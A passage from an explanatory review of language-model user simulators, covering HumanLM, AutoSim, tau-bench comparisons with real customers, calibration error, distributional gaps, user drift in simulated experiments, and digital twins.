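HumanLM starts with a description of a person, something that person responded to, and the real response. The training covers six aspects of the person's state of mind: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. For the jacket customer, the model might generate several descriptions of the emotion, such as "grateful", "annoyed" and "worried about Friday". An LLM judge scores each one from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the customer wrote. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring descriptions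 more likely. The model is also trained to write whole responses, which the judge scores in the same way. In use, the model first reasons about the person's state of mind and then writes the message.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and chats with assistants. On average, it scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each dataset, but its average score was only 13.2 out of 100. The gain was smallest on chats with assistants, the task closest to simulating our customer, where HumanLM scored 6.08, the best alternative 5.83 and UserLM 2.47. The judge in this test checked whether the simulated message made the same points as the real one, so UserLM's low score doesn't contradict its good results for natural style.

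In a separate study, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated versions. They judged HumanLM's version the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

The method can only learn feelings that leave some trace in the text. If a customer politely accepts a refund but decides never to use the shop again, the judge and the model that learns from it will both classify that customer as satisfied.

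In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua explain why their team spent a month trying to use synthetic responses, then gave up and collected real ones. They asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. The model gave a balanced answer when the prompt was simple. A more careful prompt got it to take a side, but it gave much the same reasons every time. Real commenters mocked the post, described strong feelings, or pointed out that ignoring politics is a privilege.

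They then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same method and computing power. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. This may be because human responses are far more varied and harder for a model to predict. Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset, could predict GPT-4o-mini's responses about as well as its own, but human responses much less well. Progress on synthetic data may therefore mean only that one model has learned to write like another. Wu and Khatua still think a small amount of real data could help generate better synthetic responses.

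### Changing the weights while measuring realism

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested whether a simulator can improve itself by rewriting its prompt, or whether its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have to change. The simulator plays someone looking for information through a conversational search system. With its default prompt, it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real searchers.

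An automated loop rewrote the prompt and shortened the average simulated message to 11.0 words. Zerhoudi and colleagues also trained a detector to distinguish simulated messages from real ones. They measured it by AUC, the probability that it rates a random simulated message as more artificial than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No prompt lowered the AUC below about 0.85. With real messages as examples, the model wrote messages of the right length, but the detector's AUC was still 0.94.

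To change the weights, they took these steps:

1. Train a small open model on real searchers' messages.
2. Have it write several possible messages for each point in a conversation.
3. Keep the ones that the detector rates as most human, and train the model on them.
4. Update the detector and repeat, for four rounds.

The detector's AUC fell to 0.45 after the first step, stayed between 0.42 and 0.50 in the later rounds, and ended at 0.45. Ordinary training on real messages, similar to UserLM's, therefore seems to account for nearly all of the drop, and the extra rounds brought no clear benefit on this measure.

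Three people also tried to pick out the simulated user. They caught the prompted version in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the trained version in only 4 to 11, below the 15 expected from guessing. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the trained version from a real user. But a score as low as 4 suggests that at least one person could see a difference and found the simulated user more human. This may be partly because the "real" messages came from the organisers of a search competition, not from the logs of ordinary users.

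Results on longer conversations are less encouraging. Meshi and Goldman also trained a model on real shoppers' messages, and their detector still recognised nearly all of its conversations as simulated. It judged whole conversations, which give a detector much more evidence than one short search request.

### Realistic behaviour and correct rankings come apart

AutoSim has a separate component that judges whether the passages a search system returns are relevant. Zerhoudi and colleagues used it to rank twelve search systems, and compared the ranking with one based on relevance judgements from NIST, the American standards agency. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and averages 0 for random rankings. τ was 0.66 on one year's test questions and 0.91 on those from each of the next two years.

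Making the simulated user more realistic didn't improve the ranking. The ranking stayed about as accurate when the researchers removed the description of the user, and it didn't depend on which simulator wrote the messages. Its accuracy came from the judge's ability to recognise a relevant passage, which strong language models already have. As with simulated raters, similar systems were harder to rank. Among the six most similar systems in the first year, τ was only 0.33, which could easily be chance.

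The more realistic simulator gave a much better estimate of how well a search system would serve people. On the harder of two sets of questions, real users' messages found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those same cases, the prompted simulator's messages found something relevant 57% of the time, and the trained simulator's did so 14% of the time. On a search-quality scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.02 with real users, 0.03 with the trained simulator and 0.15 with the prompted simulator. A team that required a score of at least 0.05 before launch would have approved the system if it had relied on the prompted simulator.

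Shorter messages didn't solve this. A prompt that produced nine-word messages still gave an estimate 0.087 too high. The prompted simulator was most misleading on the harder questions, where real users struggled more. On the easier questions, none of the simulators showed a clear bias, though that set had only 41 messages.

### Who holds the real messages

Every method needs real messages, though plain prompting needs them only for testing. The shop holds the best data for simulating its customers. Outside researchers tend to rely on the same few public collections. RealUserSim and UserLM depend on WildChat, and HumanLM uses it for chats with assistants, so a gap in that collection could affect all three. One such gap is in data on older people. Zhu and colleagues could identify only 38 profiles of people aged 55 or over, compared with 1,385 of people under 25.

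A customer who asks a shop for help with a jacket may not expect the shop to build a model of them. Removing names only partly addresses this. WildChat's publishers removed personal information, yet Zhu and colleagues could still extract or infer details such as age, education and gender from what people wrote. One example profile describes a woman aged 18 to 24 in Hong Kong with a bachelor's degree. The profiles also quote people's messages word for word. A trained simulator can repeat its training data too, and about 1.2% of the messages from AutoSim's trained simulator copied a real one.

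Some researchers therefore limit what they release. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses WildChat but publishes only conversation identifiers, labels and simulated messages, not the original text. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues build simulated sellers from business records and use synthetic records to protect real sellers' privacy.

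Paying people who agree to take part avoids much of this problem. Participants in the HumanLM study agreed to have their text published and were told to leave out personal details. They received $9 for a task that took 32 minutes on average. But paid participants may behave differently from real customers. Meshi and Goldman's shoppers were contractors asked to act as if they intended to buy something, and someone who isn't spending their own money may be easier to please.

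### Choosing a method

A prompted customer is a sensible start for finding obvious faults in a returns assistant. If the assistant can't handle a clear and polite request, it needs fixing, whether or not real customers write that way. Success is much weaker evidence that the assistant will work for real customers. It is best to leave instructions about mood out of the prompt unless the team checks their effect with several different models.

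A team that wants to rank systems that differ clearly on something a judge can recognise, as in AutoSim's search test, should spend its effort on the judge. Realistic messages matter more if the team wants to estimate how often real customers will succeed or to train an assistant against the simulated user. In those cases, a team with enough chats that it may lawfully use should train the simulated user on them, starting with plain imitation. The results of the training experiment described earlier also support using a simulated user that has learned from real messages.

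A team with only a few chats can put profiles or examples in the prompt, but should also run the simulator without them. Kantharuban and Mueller found that a plain prompted model sometimes matched real success rates on customer-service tasks better than several methods that added a persona. Profile methods also differ in how closely they match people. On writing tasks with the same underlying model, RealUserSim's documents differed in quality by 5.80 points on a ten-point scale from documents written by the people it simulated. The difference was 2.21 points for Kantharuban and Mueller's method, and 0.85 to 1.48 points between two people doing the same task.

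Training on aims and feelings is most promising when the team wants to know what people will object to, such as a new fee for returns. Because HumanLM's scores are low, its output is better used as a list of possible objections than as a forecast of how many customers will raise each one.

Whichever method it chooses, the team should set aside some real conversations for testing before it builds anything. It should split the conversations by customer rather than by message, as the UserLM researchers did. Otherwise the simulator may do well on the test because it has learned from the same people.

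## Testing simulated users against real ones

The most direct way to test a simulated user is to replace it with a person, keep the task and the assistant the same, and compare the results. Two teams did this in 2026 using τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent gets a database of made-up customers and orders, tools for searching and changing it, and a written policy to follow. The simulated customer gets an instruction that the agent never sees.

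In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction describes her as in debt, sad and brief. The model playing her receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

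A program then scores the agent:

reward = (1 if the database is in the expected final state, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the customer the required information, otherwise 0)

In Mei's case, the agent passes only if it returns the water bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Nobody has to judge the conversation, and in 2024 the simulated customer cost about $0.23 per retail task. But an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

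The score also depends on the simulated customer following its instruction. If the model playing Mei leaves out her conditions, the agent may do exactly what she asks and still fail. *AURA* (2025) checked 50 airline conversations by hand and found that the simulated customer departed from its instruction in 11 of them. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the original test, two annotators reviewed each conversation and found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The errors made the task impossible in 13% and 12% of conversations, respectively. A team can check for such errors before it recruits real customers.

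Yao and colleagues argue that some of these mistakes are realistic, because real customers also overlook details and don't know the shop's policy. That defence works only if simulated customers make the same mistakes as real ones, and about as often.

### Putting 451 people in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran all 165 tasks with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, who each read a customer's instruction and played that customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent.

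In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the same details in full sentences and said it couldn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three. Across all the tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used polite words in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%.

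The researchers combined such comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which has six parts. Four of them cover behaviour. For each habit they measured, such as politeness, they compared the model's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness (100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3)) and only 7 for its use of short messages. The score for each part is the average over several habits.

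The fifth part compares ratings. After each conversation, people filled in a survey about whether the agent had succeeded, how efficient it was, how human it seemed and so on. Models answered the same questions about the same conversations. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

ratings score = 100 × (1 − average absolute difference between the model's and the person's answers)

The sixth part compares how often the agent succeeds, using a calibration error explained below:

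outcomes score = 100 × (1 − calibration error)

The index is the plain average of all six. The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, next to the scores of groups of people compared with each other. The human scores are a practical noise ceiling.

| Part | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, repetition | 45.1 | 87.4 |
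| Information | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty, questions and pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 76.0 | 92.7 |

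Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. On outcomes, it was less than four points behind.

A simulator with a high index can still produce unrealistic success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the agent's success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's (a calibration error of 0.081 in both cases), yet its index of 60.3 was the fourth lowest of the 31. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but more than twice the calibration error. A team that wants to estimate success rates should therefore choose its simulator by the outcomes score.

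The behavioural scores are also rough, because they come from matching words and patterns. "Reaction to errors", for instance, counts expressions of frustration anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

Knowing how a simulator differs from people didn't make it easy to fix. The researchers wrote a new prompt for GPT-5-mini that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work.

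Models trained to imitate people did no better. UserLM, which learned from the human side of real chats, scored 62.0, and HumanLM, which learned from people's opinions and feelings, came last with 46.9. The researchers think these small models struggled to follow complicated instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

### How often the agent succeeds

By the automatic score, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%. The margin of error for the 495 human conversations is about 4 points, so the largest gap, 14 points, can't be due to chance.

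The people who played the customers often disagreed with the automatic score. They considered 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A pass therefore gave almost no indication of whether the customer thought the task was done.

The customer's verdict and the automatic score can both be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so they may leave happy after the agent has changed the wrong booking. An agent can also be right to refuse a request. The automatic score passed 81% of the conversations in which people said the agent had turned them down because of policy. Some τ-bench tasks also contain errors. What a shop needs to check depends on whether it wants correct refunds or satisfied customers.

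When asked for the customer's verdict, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed to people by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall ratings were 18% too high. But it was slightly too harsh about whether the agent had completed the task.

### A worked calibration error

Two overall success rates can match by accident. Expected calibration error, which both teams adapted from work on probability forecasts, compares them separately at each level of difficulty:

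calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of conversations × absolute gap between the two success rates)

Suppose a shop tests its returns assistant with people and with simulated customers, and gets these invented results:

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with people | Success with simulated customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
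| Medium | 40% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The overall success rate is 64% with both simulated and real users. But the calibration error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 12 points, because the simulation overstates success on easy returns and understates it by much more on hard ones. If the shop used the simulated results to decide which returns to hand to staff, it would hand over too many hard ones.

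Even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error above zero, because chance produces gaps in small samples. That is why groups of people in the Carnegie Mellon study had an error of 0.081, or about 8 points, when compared with each other. A team needs this human comparison to know whether a simulator's error is large.

The measure can also miss real differences. Suppose the shop has ten medium tasks, and the assistant succeeds on five with people and on the other five with simulated customers. Both success rates are 50%, so the gap is zero, even though the simulation was wrong about every task. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore reused 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations to compare results one at a time. They checked whether each simulated conversation had the same outcome as its paired human one, and whether the agent failed in the same way. The simulators that sounded most human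 were often not the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures.

### Which customers the simulation represents

Seshadri and colleagues used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model playing the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Part of that difference may be because Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

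To compare simulated users with people, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o playing the customer, then chose three tasks at each success level, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks.

On these tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans. These overall rates were close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

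The first of those gaps is probably exaggerated. An agent with a true success rate of one in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so it probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. Rerunning the simulation on the chosen tasks would have removed this bias. The bias can't explain the gap on the 60% tasks, because that level was already close to the average for all retail tasks.

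The gap also depended on who the customers were. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the difference grew to almost 19 points, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

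The researchers could compare all five populations only among people aged 18 to 34:

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance. The differences in calibration error may also be chance, since each group had only about 40 people.

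Every group was compared with the same default simulated customer, which can't match both a success rate of 50.6% and one of 39.4%. Seshadri and colleagues tried two simple changes to the prompt. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and home city from each country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. Anyone who adds such details to a prompt therefore has to test the result against real people from the group being simulated.

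The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A team that learned only from simulated failures might therefore spend its time on the agent's tool calls, when the more common problem is that real customers misunderstand something or leave something out.

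### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

Average rates don't show whether simulated users vary as much as real ones.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to compare the full range. They applied it to 24 simulators in these steps:

1. Take 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, the public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and summarise what each user wanted.
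2. Give each summary to the simulator and let it talk to an assistant.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, responded to answers and gave background information.
4. Convert each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and sort them into 500 clusters.
5. Compare the share of real conversations in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c).

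They used two versions of a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

forward divergence = sum over clusters of P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c))

backward divergence = sum over clusters of Q(c) × log(Q(c) / P(c))

The forward version is high when the simulator misses things that real users do. If 30% of real users but only 3% of simulated users fall into a cluster of curt messages, that cluster adds 0.30 × ln(10) = 0.69 to the forward divergence and almost nothing to the backward one. The backward version is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do, such as thanking the assistant in every message. A third measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures both problems by comparing P and Q with their average, and is 0 when P and Q are identical.

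The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, where lower means more alike. On coding, the simulator closest to real users was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.246. It did not reproduce curt, commanding users, and it added greetings and thanks that real users seldom wrote. On writing, UserLM was closest at 0.411, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.466, but UserLM had been trained on WildChat, so the test may have favoured it.

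The clusters seem to capture differences that people recognise. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same cluster, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The ranking of the simulators also changed little when the researchers varied the number of clusters or the clustering method.

The size of the gap is less certain because the real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model. Real users might have behaved differently with the newer model, so the simulators may not account for the whole gap.

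Many simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same model family. Mehri and colleagues therefore tried mixing them by picking one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding (lower is better), which beat either alone but was still eight times the figure for real users. A mixture can make up for behaviour that one simulator misses only if the other produces it, so mixing two similar simulators didn't help. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.297 alone and 0.346 when mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5.

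HumanLM did very well on coding, scoring 0.247, practically level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it came last of 31 as a τ-bench customer. A simulator that does well on one kind of conversation therefore needs a new test before a team uses it for another.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

All these measures are useful only if they give bad simulators bad scores. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting ten faults in simulated users that asked agents to make things such as apps and documents. The faults included approving broken work, favouring one agent, stopping early, pursuing the wrong goal and forgetting requirements. Of three earlier sets of tests, two caught six of the ten faults and one caught five.

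The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was poor at filtering out faulty simulated users. For five of the faults, the researchers measured how often it scored a group of sound simulated users above a group in which every user had the fault. It did so 55% to 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This makes sense because the measure is based mostly on wording, and a customer who approves broken work can be as brief and blunt as any other.

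Simulated users can have this fault without anyone planting it. In one unaltered test, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files, while another delivered only instructions for making them with a different tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou and colleagues' new tests caught all ten faults, but they designed them after seeing what the older tests missed, so the new tests could still miss other faults. One of their measures rated simulated users as more realistic when they stopped too early, because normal simulated users talked for longer than real users do.

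They also tested ranking validity directly by ranking nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed in about 1,000 sessions with each, then comparing this with rankings from six simulators. The best simulator had a Kendall's τ of 0.67, meaning it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real-user ranking. The simulator that most resembled real users as a group matched on only 26 pairs, though with nine agents that difference could be chance. An LLM judge inferred satisfaction from both the real and the simulated messages, so its mistakes could also have made the rankings look more alike than they were.

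### What a smaller human test can confirm

The τ-bench studies have important limits. The participants were paid role-players, who may not behave like real customers. The Carnegie Mellon study had only three human conversations per task, enough to estimate an overall success rate but not to show which tasks the simulators got wrong. Its participants all lived in the United States, and 89% had English as their main language.

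Each study also had people talk to only one agent. The Carnegie Mellon team repeated part of its test with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking of five simulators barely changed, but no people talked to that agent. So neither study can show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. That depends on whether the simulator's errors are about the same for every agent.

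*GAUGE* (2026) ranked 25 agents in two ways, with an LLM judge and with an automatic measure of success, and found a correlation of 0.94 between the rankings. But both rankings came from the same conversations with simulated users, so this is evidence about the judge and not about how the agents would do with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* argues that simulators are still valuable for fast, repeatable tests and broad comparisons. It recommends that researchers compare agents in simulation first, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. They should then report whether the ranking and the main conclusions held up with people.

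This is sensible advice, and the results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the human check is necessary, since even their best simulator got one pair in six wrong. The closer the agents' success rates are, the larger the human test must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 64% and 78%, a team needs about 160 independent human conversations with each agent. For a difference between 64% and 70%, it needs about 960 with each, nearly twice as many as the Carnegie Mellon team collected in total.

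## Testing whether simulated people respond to a change as real people do

The τ-bench studies compared simulated and real customers who were talking to the same agent. A research loop needs to know what happens when the agent changes. A treatment effect is the difference that a change makes to the people who receive it. If Y(1) is a pupil's test result after reading the pizza explanation, and Y(0) is the same pupil's result after reading the rule, then:

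average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all pupils

Nobody can observe both results for one pupil, because a pupil who has read one explanation can't unread it. An A/B test instead assigns each pupil to one of the two explanations at random. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same mix of pupils, so the difference between their average results estimates the treatment effect.

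A simulator can match average behaviour closely and still get the effect of a change wrong. Suppose 50% of real pupils solve a test question after reading the rule and 55% after reading the pizza explanation. A simulator that predicts 52% and 51% is within 4 points both times but wrongly predicts that fewer pupils will solve the question after the pizza explanation. A simulator that is 25 points too high both times gets the effect exactly right because the errors cancel.

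### When the treatment changes the simulated person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may simulate a different pupil when a team changes the explanation. This weakens an apparent advantage of simulation, which is that a team can give both explanations to the same pupil. The prompt describes only part of a person, such as "a twelve-year-old", and the model infers the rest from its other input, including the explanation being tested. In the text that models learn from, people have often chosen what they read, and pupils who are confident at maths are more likely to choose a technical explanation. A technical explanation can therefore make the model respond as a more confident pupil would. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

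Let L be the attributes in the prompt, X the person's full set of attributes, A the treatment (1 or 0) and Y the outcome. A randomised experiment with real people measures:

average outcome = sum over X of E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L)

The simulation measures:

average outcome = sum over X of E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

Only the last term differs. In the real experiment, the mix of people doesn't depend on the treatment. In the simulation it can.

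Here is an invented example in which the simulator predicts each type of pupil perfectly:

| | Rule | Pizza | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident pupils who solve the question | 70% | 75% | +5 points |
| Other pupils who solve it | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| Confident pupils' share of the real group | 50% | 50% | |
| Real average | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Confident pupils' share of the simulated group | 70% | 40% | |
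| Simulated average | 58% | 51% | −7 points |

The pizza explanation helps every pupil, but the simulation shows it doing harm. The share of confident pupils is 30 points lower in the pizza group, and confident pupils do 40 points better than the others, which creates a selection bias of −12 points (−0.3 × 40). In general:

real effect = simulated effect − selection bias

Here that gives −7 − (−12) = +5. Simulating more pupils wouldn't remove the bias.

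### Detecting and reducing user drift

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something the treatment can't change, known as a negative control outcome. For the pupils, this could be last year's maths mark. The measure of drift is the total variation distance between the answers in the two groups:

distance = ½ × sum over answers of |P(answer | A = 1, L) − P(answer | A = 0, L)|

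If 70% of one group and 40% of the other report a high mark, the distance is 0.3. As with calibration error, chance alone keeps the distance above zero, so a team should also run the same treatment twice to see how much distance chance produces.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in two settings. In one, simulated survey respondents read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how important it was to reduce illegal immigration. In the other, simulated users asked for a book or film, and the assistant described one in a favourable or unfavourable way. The negative controls included race, citizenship and political party. Most models drifted substantially. The two models that Lin and colleagues expected to be weakest at inferring context drifted very little in the film experiment, so the problem may be worse in more capable models.

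The remedy is to specify more of the person:

1. After the treatment, ask the simulated person about something relevant that the prompt left out, such as how often they read reviews.
2. Choose one of their answers at random, drawing equally from both conditions.
3. Add it to the person's description in both conditions.
4. Run the experiment again, and repeat until the negative controls are similar enough.

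This reduced drift in many cases, and the simulated effects changed over the first few rounds before stabilising. Questions closely related to the experiment helped most. Adding general facts such as region, income and education sometimes increased drift at first, which is a concern because researchers usually put those facts in a persona. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the method had little effect in the book and film experiments.

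Choosing good negative controls is also difficult. Some of the survey controls asked about other political priorities, such as terrorism, and a statement about border security might change a real person's answers to those questions. Lin and colleagues showed that the two simulated groups became more alike, which is necessary for a fair comparison, but they didn't check whether the adjusted effects matched those in real people.

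### Agents built from two-hour interviews

A much longer description of each person should leave the model less to invent. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated everything except the interview two weeks later.

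The project became known for the claim that its agents were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did after two weeks. Agents given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how well each method predicted answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

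| Method | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interviews clearly added information, but 87% is less impressive given that a method that used no information about the individual reached 75%. Most of the benefit came from a small part of the interview, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when a random 80% of the transcript was removed. In the economic games, where people played for real money, none of the simulations predicted choices reliably better than the sample average.

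The five experiments are the part most relevant to a research loop. Park and colleagues measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual responses. Agents given interviews and survey answers overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for agents given demographic facts. The required sample size shrinks with the square of the effect, so a team that planned a real experiment around an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about 1/24 of the people it needed.

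The agents ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, though across only five experiments. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people. They founded it after collecting the data and doing the first analyses, but before the later revisions.

### Centaur and what it learned

Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a language model further trained on people's choices rather than their self-descriptions. The training data contained more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychological tasks. Pirolli (2025) acknowledges in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicted behaviour better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks.

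Researchers dispute what this shows about the mind. An early version of the work called Centaur the first truly unified model of human cognition, a claim its creators toned down before publication. Pirolli argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar case using a task in which some people plan ahead and others mostly repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Centaur reproduced the mix of these strategies across participants. Under LAPITHS, a framework for comparing a model's performance with its structure, Centaur resembles people in its output but departs from the constraints that theories of human learning propose.

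A product team may not care how Centaur reaches a correct prediction, but the criticism matters more when a change differs from anything in the training data. A model that has learned how people behave in 160 tasks could accurately predict their behaviour in a slightly altered gambling game and still have no basis for predicting how a pupil responds to a new kind of explanation. Centaur would therefore need testing on the kind of change the team plans to make.

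### Predicting groups and predicting individuals

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular person. An average treatment effect compares groups, so twins could in principle predict it well even if they simulated individuals poorly.

Digital twins often fail to capture what distinguishes one person from another. Park and colleagues found that agents given only a person's demographic facts matched that person's answers 61% of the time, but matched the answers of a simulation with no personal information 75% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation 64%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that detailed personal data improved individual predictions only marginally. On average, its twins did about as well as a conventional statistical model trained on roughly 75 human responses.

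A large test on social media posts shows why accuracy in predicting individuals' reactions should be compared with a baseline. According to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 posts with 70.7% accuracy, but always predicting the most common response would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, the best models predicted only whether each person would like or dislike a post. Their average accuracy across the two answers was about 65.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned a little about individuals.

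Group results are often better, but their accuracy varies by question. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which digital twins of its survey panel came within 5 percentage points of the real results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 often succeeded on different questions, so a team without the real survey would have struggled to tell which model to trust on each one.

The strongest evidence on treatment effects comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate the responses in each condition. Its predictions of the 469 effects were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt,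 Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects.

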